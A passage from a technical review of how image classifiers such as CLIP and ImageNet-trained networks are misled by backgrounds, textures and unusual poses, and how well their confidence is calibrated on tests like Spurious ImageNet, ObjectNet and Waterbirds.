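| Bird feeder, "hummingbird" | 6 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Buildings by a canal, "gondola" | 8 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| US flag, "flagpole" | 7 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The ten probabilities for the flags, for example, add up to 7.0. The three images that did not mislead the network contribute at most 1.5, so the other seven contribute at least 5.5. These measurements directly show high confidence in an absent object, but they come from 30 pictures and a network with only 57.4% accuracy on ImageNet.

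Neuhaus and colleagues use the same decomposition to reduce these errors without retraining, by subtracting a spurious component's contribution from the logit whenever it is positive. This lowered the mean probabilities on the three sets to 0.13, 0.13 and 0.05, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. The benefit was much smaller for large modern networks.

### Whether the probabilities separate cues from objects

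Neuhaus and colleagues tested dozens of stronger networks by comparing class probabilities on Spurious ImageNet with those on genuine test images. Their score is an area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a random genuine quill, say, gets a higher "quill" probability than a random cue-only image. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The averages over the 100 classes show a clear benefit from pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection:

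| Network | ImageNet only | Larger ImageNet, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | Larger ImageNet, no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |

The larger collection has separate classes for some of the cues, such as flags and bird feeders, so a network trained on it can assign the probability to "flag" instead of "flagpole". Fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1,000 classes removes that option, which probably explains part of the fall in the last step. Models pretrained on even larger web collections did not do better. A fine-tuned CLIP model with a large ViT scored 0.912.

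Class probabilities therefore tend to be lower when only the cue is present, even in networks that the cue misleads. But a network with a high AUC can still make many errors. A fine-tuned ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 for quills, yet it labelled more than 70% of the cue-only images, which show handwriting, as "quill", with only somewhat less confidence than it had on real quills. As with Model C earlier, a user could remove these errors only by knowing where to set the threshold. For ice hockey pucks the AUC was 0.69, and the network misclassified every cue-only image. The puck is so small in most training photographs that the network seems to have learned hockey players and rinks instead. In some fine-tuned networks the AUC for flagpoles and a few other classes was close to 0.5, so no threshold on the class probability would help.

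This AUC is the closest available comparison between confidence on misled and on correct predictions, but it also includes cue-only images that a network classified as something else and genuine images that it got wrong. It does not measure calibration, because lowering every probability in the same way would leave the score unchanged.

### What larger CLIP models do better

CLIP improves with size on this kind of test. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) compared four CLIP models, from the small ViT-B/32 to the much larger ViT-H/14. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites CLIP's features as a sum of a few components chosen from 30,000. Many of these components correspond to something a person can name. They then looked for images that scored highly for a class they didn't belong to, and flagged any component that contributed far more to those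 scores than it usually did for images in the class.

Dreyer and colleagues found more than 220 failures of four kinds. Some involve words with two meanings, such as "crane", and others involve compound names, such as "Egyptian cat". A third kind occurs when text in the picture misleads the model. The fourth involves visual cues like those in Spurious ImageNet, from which the study also took 50 known examples. Larger models were consistently better at telling genuine images from these distractors, but even the largest had problems with all four kinds.

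The result also depends on how a user turns CLIP into a classifier. CLIP with written class names was less sensitive to spurious visual cues than a linear probe trained on the same image features, but it was worse with ambiguous class names and text in the picture. As on ImageNet-A, the probe has probably learned misleading features from ImageNet's photographs. Putting the class name into a template such as "an image of..." helped with text in the picture but less with ambiguous names.

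Dreyer and colleagues ranked images by their score for a single class name, so they did not measure softmax confidence over a list of classes.

Researchers trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the features of a CLIP model for skin images, and found that it treated a red tint as a sign of harmless skin. When they added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. After they retrained the classifier with random variation along the "red" direction of the features, the same colour change lowered accuracy on melanomas by only about 5 points. They reported accuracy but not confidence, so it is unknown whether the classifier's confidence on the missed melanomas was low enough for a doctor to review them.

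### Moving objects to new backgrounds

To measure how far a background can outweigh a visible object, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Their test set, ImageNet-9, has nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images each. In one version, the new background comes from another image of the same class. In another, it comes from an image of a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy:

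$$\text{BG-gap} = \text{acc}(\text{same-class background}) - \text{acc}(\text{random background})$$

The same-class version controls for the effect of cutting and pasting, which lowered accuracy considerably on its own. Networks trained on ImageNet were 11 to 21 points less accurate on pasted images with backgrounds of the right class than on the original photographs. Random backgrounds lowered their accuracy by a further 6 to 14 points. For networks trained only on the nine broad classes, this further drop was 13 to 22 points.

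Backgrounds were also useful by themselves. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed still classified 40% to 50% of the original photographs correctly, while guessing would get 11%. A network classified about 35% of the original test images correctly but got them wrong once the object was pasted onto a random background. Some of those failures come from the pasting itself, so 35% probably overestimates how often the network needs the background.

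Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found at least one that made the network predict the background's class. The most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects. These figures describe what an attacker could achieve by choosing backgrounds, so they overstate the risk from ordinary photographs. Training on images with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered it on the original photographs, where the background often helps identify the object.

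More accurate networks extracted more information from backgrounds but were also less easily misled by them. CLIP is even less easily misled. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.9% accuracy for a large CLIP model on random backgrounds, while no network in the original study exceeded 78%. Neither study measured calibration on these images.

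Rubinstein and colleagues used the model's certainty to find the object in an image. They divided each image into segments, classified every segment separately, and kept the one with the least uncertain prediction. Their measure of uncertainty was entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes, averaged over five CLIP models. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, this measure separated objects from backgrounds well, with an AUC of 89.6%. But on ImageNet-9's random backgrounds, choosing segments this way lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.6%. When they used the true label to pick the best segment instead, accuracy rose to 95.2%. A good segment was therefore usually available, but the most certain prediction sometimes came from a different one, probably because a piece of background can also get a confident prediction.

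### Ranking ordinary photographs by their cues

Cutting and pasting produces unnatural pictures. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, avoid this by sorting real photographs according to how strongly they show the cues. They also begin with a robust network and have people mark which of its features are spurious for each class. They checked 5,000 pairs of a class and a feature and judged 630 of them spurious, in 357 classes. The spuriosity of an image x in class c is then

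$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}(c)|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

where 𝒮(c) is the set of spurious features, r_i(x) is how strongly feature i responds to the image, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that response within the class. An otter in water scores high and an otter on land scores low. The spurious gap is a model's accuracy on high-scoring images minus its accuracy on low-scoring ones.

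Wang, Moayeri and colleagues tested 89 models, and all of them had lower accuracy overall on images with weak cues. The models also tended to have large gaps on the same classes, regardless of how they had been trained. The researchers conclude that the training data matter far more than the training method. A second network is therefore less likely to catch the first one's mistakes, since both have probably learned the same cue.

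A few classes had negative gaps, meaning the models did worse when the cue was present. This can happen when the cue is more strongly associated with another class. Many of these images also had wrong labels or showed several objects, so some of the apparent errors may be correct answers, as on ImageNet-A.

The spurious gap is a difference in accuracy and doesn't take confidence into account. The same ranking would work well for testing calibration, because both groups contain unaltered photographs of the same classes.

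### CounterAnimal, a test built around CLIP's failures

CLIP's good results on background tests may be partly due to how researchers chose the images. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, point out that most such tests target the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet. They built the CounterAnimal dataset to target CLIP's weaknesses instead. The project's page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, lists 7,174 photographs of animals in common settings and 5,926 in less common ones, covering 45 ImageNet classes. One CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% of those on grass.

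Networks trained only on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP between CounterAnimal's two groups. But Wang, Lin and colleagues had picked the pairs of backgrounds because a CLIP model's accuracy dropped sharply between them. This biases the comparison against CLIP, whereas ImageNet-A is biased in its favour. CounterAnimal therefore shows that CLIP has its own problems with backgrounds, but not that it has more of them than other networks. Larger CLIP models and better training data reduced these problems.

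Tu and colleagues provide a more neutral comparison using ImageNet-X, which labels ordinary ImageNet validation images for factors such as an unusual background. CLIP models did about as well on the images labelled for background as other networks with the same overall accuracy. Both this result and CounterAnimal's concern only accuracy.

### How much of the gap comes from the background

To test how much of the gap on CounterAnimal comes from backgrounds, Rubinstein and colleagues cut out each animal, enlarged it and placed it on grey. CLIP's gap shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. They conclude from the remaining gap that the photographs in uncommon settings are also harder for other reasons.

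Their method picks the segment with the highest probability for the true label, which a real user could not do. Picking the segment by entropy instead gave a gap of 8.8 points, so this choice hardly affects the conclusion. A more serious problem is that enlarging the animal may help for reasons unrelated to the background, as it did on ImageNet-A. The background's share of the gap could then be even smaller than the 6.5 points that disappeared. Plain grey is also an unusual background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses black, white and random noise as neutral backgrounds, which makes a result less dependent on any one of them.

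Rubinstein and colleagues also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts a mask marking the relevant region of the image. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence against the background explanation, because AlphaCLIP still receives the whole image and may use the background.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) examined which part of the image led to each error. They grouped similar patches of an image, blocked CLIP from using one group at a time, and measured how far the image's similarity to the predicted class fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the most important patches lay mainly outside the object. For a mid-sized CLIP model, 6.23% of errors in the common settings and 7.26% in the uncommon ones were background-driven. About 60% of errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar labelled "cheetah".

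The error rates were 32.1% in the common settings and 46.6% in the uncommon ones. Background-driven errors therefore made up about 2.0% of all images in the common settings and 3.4% in the uncommon ones, which explains only 1.4 of the 14.5 points between the two error rates. In Rubinstein and colleagues' experiment, the background could account for up to 6.5 of 15.0 points. The two studies used different CLIP models, but their different definitions of a background error probably explain more of the discrepancy. If an animal looks almost equally like a jaguar and a cheetah, a small contribution from the grass can decide the answer even though most of the evidence comes from the animal. Removing the grass would correct such an error, but the patch method would attribute it to the animal.

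### COVAR and the effect of object size

Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR to vary one factor at a time. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. They then made 11 altered versions of each of the resulting 33,000 images, changing the object's size, position or orientation, which brought the total to 396,000 images.

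The new backgrounds alone lowered the accuracy of a mid-sized CLIP model by an average of 23.78 points. The drop ranged from almost nothing to more than 50 points, depending on the class. The background drove 15.6% of errors, up from 6.7% on CounterAnimal. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the editing model, which can alter an object while moving it to a new background.

Shrinking the object had a much larger effect on background errors than flipping or rotating it. The last column below multiplies each model's error rate on the resized images by the background's share of its errors:

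| Model and training data | Accuracy, new background | Background-driven share of errors | Accuracy, also resized | Background-driven share of errors, also resized | Background-driven errors as a share of all resized images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 35.5% | 24.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% | 21.7% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 50.7% | 38.4% |
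| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 27.2% | 30.5% | 22.2% |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI | 63.3% | 25.3% | 36.9% | 42.3% | 26.7% |
| ViT-H/14 at higher resolution, DFN-5B | 65.2% | 15.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% | 18.5% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that size alone does not remove a model's reliance on backgrounds. Of the two LAION models, for example, ViT-bigG is much larger than ViT-L but makes only slightly fewer background-driven errors. The two DataComp models differ mainly in patch size, and the one with smaller patches, which keep more detail of small objects, makes far fewer of these errors. Dreyer and colleagues found that larger CLIP models separate genuine images from distractors better. Their finding is compatible with that conclusion, because a model can improve at ranking images and still make many wrong predictions.

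COVAR measures accuracy and the source of errors, but not confidence. The patch method also doesn't show how confident a background-driven error is, because it divides up the evidence for an answer regardless of how strong that evidence was. The 2026 supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* reports that CLIP is 88.36% accurate overall on another dataset, NICO, but only around 30% accurate on a few combinations of object and background, such as cars in water, which it may label "ship".

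### Shape against texture

Texture can mislead a classifier even if the background is neutral. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues introduced the cue-conflict test, which uses a technique called style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the surface of another. One image has the outline of a boat and the texture of a chair. The classifier chooses among 16 everyday categories, and its shape bias is

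$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where N_shape is the number of images it assigns to the category of the shape, and N_texture the number it assigns to the category of the texture. All other answers drop out. A model that chooses the shape 30 times, the texture 20 times and something else 50 times has a shape bias of 0.6, although it recognised the shape in only 30% of the images. Geirhos and colleagues found that people mostly went by shape and ImageNet-trained convolutional networks mostly by texture.

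CLIP's shape bias is closer to that of people. Tu and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models had a stronger shape bias than the other groups of networks they tested, even when CLIP's image encoder was convolutional. Model size does not explain the difference, because of two models trained on the same 80 million image-text pairs, the larger ViT-L/14 had a shape bias of 0.54 and the smaller ViT-B/32 had 0.63. Tu and colleagues suspect that the cause is learning to match images with text.

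Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet weakened its preference for shape to a level similar to that of other networks with large-scale pretraining. Using larger input images during fine-tuning weakened it further in all seven pairs of models compared. For the largest model, ViT-H/14, a higher resolution raised ImageNet accuracy from 88% to 89% but lowered the shape bias from 0.51 to 0.42. Accuracy on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs repainted with unrelated textures, fell from 32% to 28%. Sharper images may make fine surface detail easier to use. A model can therefore improve on ordinary ImageNet while becoming more vulnerable to misleading textures.

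Tu and colleagues measured calibration on several other test sets but not on the cue-conflict images, where it would be hard to define because it requires a correct answer. Whether a boat-shaped object with a chair's texture is a boat is partly a matter of convention, and a model that gave boat and chair a probability of 0.5 each would arguably be describing the picture well. Shape bias records only which category the model gave the higher probability, so a slight preference for boat counts the same as certainty.

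### The challenge to the texture-bias claim

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cue-conflict test exaggerates the difference between networks and people. The transferred textures also carry colour and fragments of the original object's shape. They cover the background as well as the object, so they take up more of the picture. The people in the original experiment also answered by clicking on icons that showed category outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

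Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges. To disrupt shape, they cut the image into squares and shuffled them, using a 3 × 3 grid for the overall outline and a 6 × 6 grid for local parts. The test had 800 images in 16 categories, and 20 people took part. The figures below give accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered images:

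| Viewer | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|
| People | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 65% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% with the overall outline disrupted, so it relied most on local shape. Better training of the same architecture removed much of this reliance.

These results are compatible with a preference for texture when cues conflict. A network may classify a hybrid image by its texture because texture is the more prominent cue, yet still perform well on ordinary photographs after their texture is removed. The conflict test is more relevant to confident errors because its images contain a misleading texture, rather than just lacking texture.

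The comparison between texture and shape is also uneven. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of an image's texture intact, while shuffling on the 6 × 6 grid left less than 18% of its shape. Part of the difference between 80% and 28% may exist because the tests removed less texture than shape.

They added up a network's probabilities for all the ImageNet classes in each category and counted an answer as correct if the right category's total exceeded 0.5. Taking the highest-scoring category instead gave nearly the same pattern. Both rules counted a wrong answer at 0.55 the same as one at 0.99.

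## Unusual viewpoints and ObjectNet

Photographers usually show objects upright and from a familiar side, so training sets contain few overturned chairs or teapots viewed from above. ObjectNet is a test set of photographs with deliberately varied poses, camera angles and backgrounds. Unlike ImageNet-A, it was assembled without using a classifier to select images, which makes it a fairer test of confidence.

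### How workers photographed the objects

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. A phone app named an object and assigned one of four rooms, one of three camera angles (from above, at 45 degrees or from the side) and one of 50 rotations. It showed the required pose as an animated box with labelled faces. Workers saw no example photographs, because these might have steered them towards typical-looking objects. They matched the assigned rotation to within about 20 degrees.

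The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 images, and the researchers kept 50,000. These cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids training on the images.

ObjectNet avoids the selection effect that inflates overconfidence on ImageNet-A, because the poses were random and the people who checked the images did not know which ones a model would get wrong. One exclusion did favour harder images. Barbu and colleagues removed photographs of screens, about 23% of the submissions, partly because models recognise them very easily. But they excluded the whole category without testing a model on each image, so the effect on calibration scores should be small.

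Six networks trained on ImageNet, published between 2012 and 2018, scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet images of the same 113 classes. A ResNet-152 classified 29% of the ObjectNet images correctly. Retraining its last layer on 64 ObjectNet images per class raised its accuracy to 50%, so unfamiliarity with the style of the photographs explains only part of the drop. In a pilot test, seven people identified which objects were present with about 95% accuracy.

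### Why the drop is hard to divide among its causes

Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the three things they varied. They report gaps between the best and worst settings of 15 points each for background and camera angle, and 20 points for rotation. But they ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging, which produces a gap even if the setting has no effect.

The size of that artefact can be estimated. A class has about 164 images, or 41 per room. At an accuracy of 29%, chance alone would separate the best and worst of four equally difficult rooms by roughly 13 to 15 points, about the whole gap reported for background. For the three camera angles, chance would account for about 10 of the 15 points. ObjectNet therefore shows that the combination of changes is hard for these networks, but not how much of the difficulty comes from viewpoint.

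### Cropped objects and missing classes

Many ObjectNet photographs show several objects but have only one label. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the original test gave whole scenes to networks trained mostly on pictures of single objects. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the 113 shared classes and ran six networks on the cropped pictures. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than in his own tests on the whole images. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%.

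Borji's whole-image results were lower than the published ones, possibly because the two teams prepared the images differently. Compared with the published results, cropping recovered only about 10 to 15 points. Even if cropping added 30 points to the best published result, accuracy would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet. He concludes that ObjectNet is still a hard test. As on ImageNet-A, cropping also enlarges the object, so the gain does not come only from removing other objects.

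Borji also found wrong labels and some objects that people could hardly recognise. A later paper, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), repeats the cropping test and points out that ObjectNet has no labels for the other objects in each scene. Some apparent confident errors may therefore be correct answers, as with the wrong labels in ImageNet-A. Neither paper measured how much cropping changes calibration.

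The usual test also leaves out 200 of the 313 classes, because a classifier trained on ImageNet has no outputs for them. Image-text models can be given all 313 class names, which makes the test broader. A longer list of names lowers confidence, so ObjectNet results are comparable only if they use the same list.

### Rotating an object while the background stays fixed

Computer graphics make it possible to change only an object's pose. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) rendered 17 detailed 3D objects, including a forklift and a park bench, against three backgrounds each. They rotated each object around three axes in two-degree steps to produce 27,540 images, then tested 38 networks. Accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 points lower on unusual poses than on objects within 10 degrees of upright, with an average drop of 29.5 points.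 Accuracy was lowest at rotations of 90 degrees.

Networks pretrained on more images generally lost less accuracy. The best was an EfficientNet-NoisyStudent pretrained on 300 million images, which lost 14.5 points. CLIP did not fit this trend, which Abbas and Deny link to its lack of fine-tuning on ImageNet. Adding to CLIP's captions that the object might be upside down helped only slightly.

The weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright behind a rotated object, but the best networks did better when the background turned with the object. The best networks also improved when plain grey replaced the natural background, so an upright scene behind a rotated object seems to cause some of their errors.

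When Abbas and Deny both rotated and shrank the objects, accuracy was close to the product of the accuracies for each change alone. If the same pattern held for three changes, a network that is right 80% of the time after each one alone would be right only about 51% of the time after all three. This may help explain why ObjectNet, which varies several things at once, lowers accuracy so much.

Ordinary changes of viewpoint reduce accuracy much less. Abbas and Deny also tested networks on frames from videos that people filmed while walking around real objects. People walking around an object see its back and sides but rarely see it overturned. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2 photographs of the same ten classes, and four networks, including two CLIP models, had nearly the same accuracy on both.

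### What people can do with more time

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 people and a range of models on 147 rendered images without backgrounds. For each image, they chose between the right name and one wrong name, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. People saw each image for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and later saw it again for as long as they liked.

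| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The classifiers' accuracy on the rotated images understates how well they would do on random poses. An EfficientNet had misclassified 45 of the 96 images, and its wrong answer became the alternative name for those images. The five classifiers averaged 54.2% on those 45 and 80.0% on the other 51. Ollikka and colleagues estimate that the EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two groups accordingly gives the classifiers about 76%, above 67.1% but still far below the accuracy of people with unlimited time.

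The selection probably also makes SigLIP look better relative to the five classifiers, which had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, like the EfficientNet, and so were more likely to share its mistakes. Gemini's result is harder to attribute to the selection, because its accuracy differed by only 4.7 points between the two groups of images. In 2024, one general-purpose model could already nearly match people on this task, although choosing between two names is much easier than choosing among 1,000.

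People took about two seconds to answer when they had no time limit. Earlier experiments found that people take longer to name an object the further it is turned from upright. The five classifiers do the same amount of computation for every image, so only their scores could indicate that a pose is difficult. Ollikka and colleagues recorded which of the two names scored higher but did not record the size of the difference.

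### CLIP's weakness on pose

Tu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested models on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-X images labelled as showing an unusual pose, CLIP models did worse than other models with the same overall accuracy. They also did worse on partly visible objects, but better on six other factors, including small objects and unusual textures.

Training data mattered here too, as CLIP models trained on OpenAI's data did better on unusual poses than those trained on LAION. Tu and colleagues suspect that CLIP's weakness on these poses comes partly from how its training alters images, which can improve robustness to some changes while reducing it to others. CLIP's high accuracy on many shifted test sets is therefore weak evidence that it will recognise an overturned object. This comparison, like those using rendered objects, measured only accuracy.

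### Whether confidence falls as an object turns

The most direct evidence on confidence comes from Inception-v3, an older convolutional network trained only on ImageNet. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested it on renderings of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and things found on streets, at random rotations and positions. On 36 common views of each object, the network's accuracy was 83% and its mean confidence was 0.78. On random poses, its median accuracy over the 30 objects was 3.09%.

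People would also fail to recognize objects in some of these poses, because the object could be tiny or so close that only part of it was visible. Accuracy was far higher on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side, so rotation seems to cause many of the failures.

Confidence also fell, to a median of 0.21 on wrong answers and 0.41 on right ones for a typical object. Nearly all the answers were wrong, so accuracy fell by about 80 points, while typical confidence fell by nearly 60. The network was slightly underconfident on common views but overconfident on random ones, with confidence exceeding accuracy by very roughly 0.2. This resembles the pattern under heavy corruption, where confidence also falls less than accuracy.

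Errors with a confidence of at least 0.7 were spread almost evenly over all angles and positions. Rejecting predictions with a confidence below 0.7 would remove most of the errors on a typical object, but also more than half of the few correct answers.

Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that would cause the network to misclassify an object as a particular wrong class. The best search method succeeded in 92% of attempts for a typical pair of object and class, but the median confidence in the wrong class was only 0.41. Poses that change the network's answer are much easier to find than poses that produce very confident errors.

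"Strike (with) a Pose" reports that a ResNet-50 also misclassified 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9. This is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it seems, because a network that fails on about 97% of random poses would misclassify nearly all of these anyway. Only 27.7% of the ResNet-50's errors had the same wrong label as Inception-v3's.

Training on rotated objects reduced confident errors but did not remove them. After Alcorn and colleagues trained an AlexNet on misclassified renderings of the 30 objects, its error rate on those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven objects outside the training set, the error rate fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%, and the rate of errors with confidence above 0.7 fell from 48.2% to 33.3%. Alcorn and colleagues describe the test poses as random in one part of the paper and adversarial in another, so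 these rates may be too high for random poses.

No comparable measurement of confidence at each angle appears to exist for CLIP or the newer encoders.

### Calibration on ObjectNet

Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, measured the ECE of CLIP on ObjectNet before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Their results for the mid-sized ViT-B/16 were:

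| Version of CLIP | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | ObjectNet accuracy | ObjectNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.33% | 0.057 | 54.17% | 0.078 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.53% | 0.088 | 52.56% | 0.275 |
| LP-FT | 82.47% | 0.051 | 54.45% | 0.212 |
| FLYP | 82.69% | 0.064 | 54.86% | 0.238 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.30% | 0.038 | 54.38% | 0.132 |
| CaRot | 83.13% | 0.047 | 56.60% | 0.108 |

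LP-FT first trains a linear layer on the frozen features and then updates the whole image encoder. FLYP keeps CLIP's original task of matching images with captions. CaRot, which Oh and colleagues propose, and Lipsum-FT both add terms to the training loss.

Zero-shot CLIP and LP-FT have almost the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but LP-FT's ECE is 2.7 times as high. On ordinary ImageNet images, LP-FT is more accurate and has a slightly lower ECE, so someone comparing the models only on those images would choose LP-FT without knowing that its confidence is much less reliable on ObjectNet.

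ECE does not show the direction of the error, but overconfidence is the likely explanation for standard fine-tuning. Temperature scaling fitted on ImageNet lowered this model's ECE on both ImageNet and ObjectNet, reaching 0.182 on the latter. If all of the original 0.275 came from overconfidence, the model's mean confidence on ObjectNet was about 0.80. That also sets a minimum for its mean confidence on wrong answers. With accuracy a, signed gap g and mean confidence c_wrong on the errors,

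$$c_{\text{wrong}} \ge \frac{g}{1-a} = \frac{0.2753}{0.4744} \approx 0.58$$

The minimum for mean confidence on wrong answers assumes a confidence of 1 in every correct answer. If the mean confidence on correct answers was 0.9, the mean on wrong ones was about 0.69. For zero-shot CLIP, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.17, so its mistakes could have been much less confident.

The standard fine-tuned model was badly calibrated even on images that were not adversarially filtered. Its ECE was 0.300 on ImageNet-A, only slightly lower on ObjectNet, and 0.254 on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. Its accuracy on the three sets was between 44% and 53%. Much of its calibration error on ImageNet-A may therefore reflect general difficulty with unfamiliar images rather than the effects of adversarial filtering.

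A larger CLIP model was more accurate on ObjectNet but hardly better calibrated. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 40.3% with a ResNet-50 encoder to 66.6% with ViT-L/14, while expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 0.090 to 0.085. Fine-tuning the larger model with FLYP barely changed its accuracy, at 66.2%, but raised its ECE to 0.190. Nobody appears to have published an ObjectNet calibration error for Perception Encoder, SigLIP 2 or DINOv3.

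## Rare subpopulations hidden by average calibration

The calibration errors for ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are averages over whole test sets, and an average can be near zero even when a model is badly overconfident on a small part of the set. Suppose a model classifies 10,000 images, each with a confidence of 0.9. It correctly classifies 92.1% of the 9,500 images that show common kinds of scene and 50% of the 500 that show a rare kind. Its overall accuracy is about 0.9, so the signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) and the ECE are both about zero. On the rare images alone, the signed gap is 0.40.

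If group k makes up a share π_k of the images and has a signed gap of g_k, the overall gap is

$$g = \sum_k \pi_k\, g_k$$

The common images have a gap of only −0.021, but there are 19 times as many of them, so they cancel the rare images' gap of 0.40 in the average. The rare images are 5% of the set and produce about a quarter of the errors. Temperature scaling would change nothing, because average confidence already matches average accuracy.

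*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that prompt-tuned CLIP is underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. Because the errors have opposite signs, a signed calibration gap averaged over both sets of classes would understate both.

### Measuring calibration within groups

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group on a given list. Worst-group ECE is the highest ECE in any of them:

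$$\text{WGA} = \min_g \text{acc}_g, \qquad \text{worst-group ECE} = \max_g \text{ECE}_g$$

Worst-group ECE is hard to estimate for small groups because bins with few images inflate ECE. If 60 images are spread evenly over 15 bins, the measured accuracy in a bin where half the answers are right will be off by about 19 percentage points on average, by chance alone. Taking the maximum over groups inflates the estimate further, because it tends to select groups whose ECE is high by chance. The signed gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy needs no bins and is less noisy.

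Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a stricter requirement. Applied to a classifier's confidence, it demands that for every group G in a specified family and every confidence value c,

$$\bigl|\,P(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c,\ \text{image in } G) - c\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

where α is a small tolerance. The groups may overlap, so one photograph can count towards "waterbirds", "land backgrounds" and "waterbirds on land". The model with a confidence of 0.9 on every image is calibrated, but it fails multicalibration for any family that includes the rare group. The family can't include every possible set of images, because one such set is the images that the model gets wrong, where accuracy is zero by definition. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which groups matter, and a model can pass the test while failing on a group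 that nobody listed.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

The two standard image tests of rare groups come from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019). Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. The other test uses CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the rare group is blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

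A ResNet-50 with ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on its worst group, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. The network classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, so it had fitted the rare examples but did not generalize well from them to new images. The worst group's low accuracy barely affects the average because the group is so small. If the worst Waterbirds group is the one with 56 training images, its errors account for only about 0.5 percentage points of the 2.7% overall error rate.

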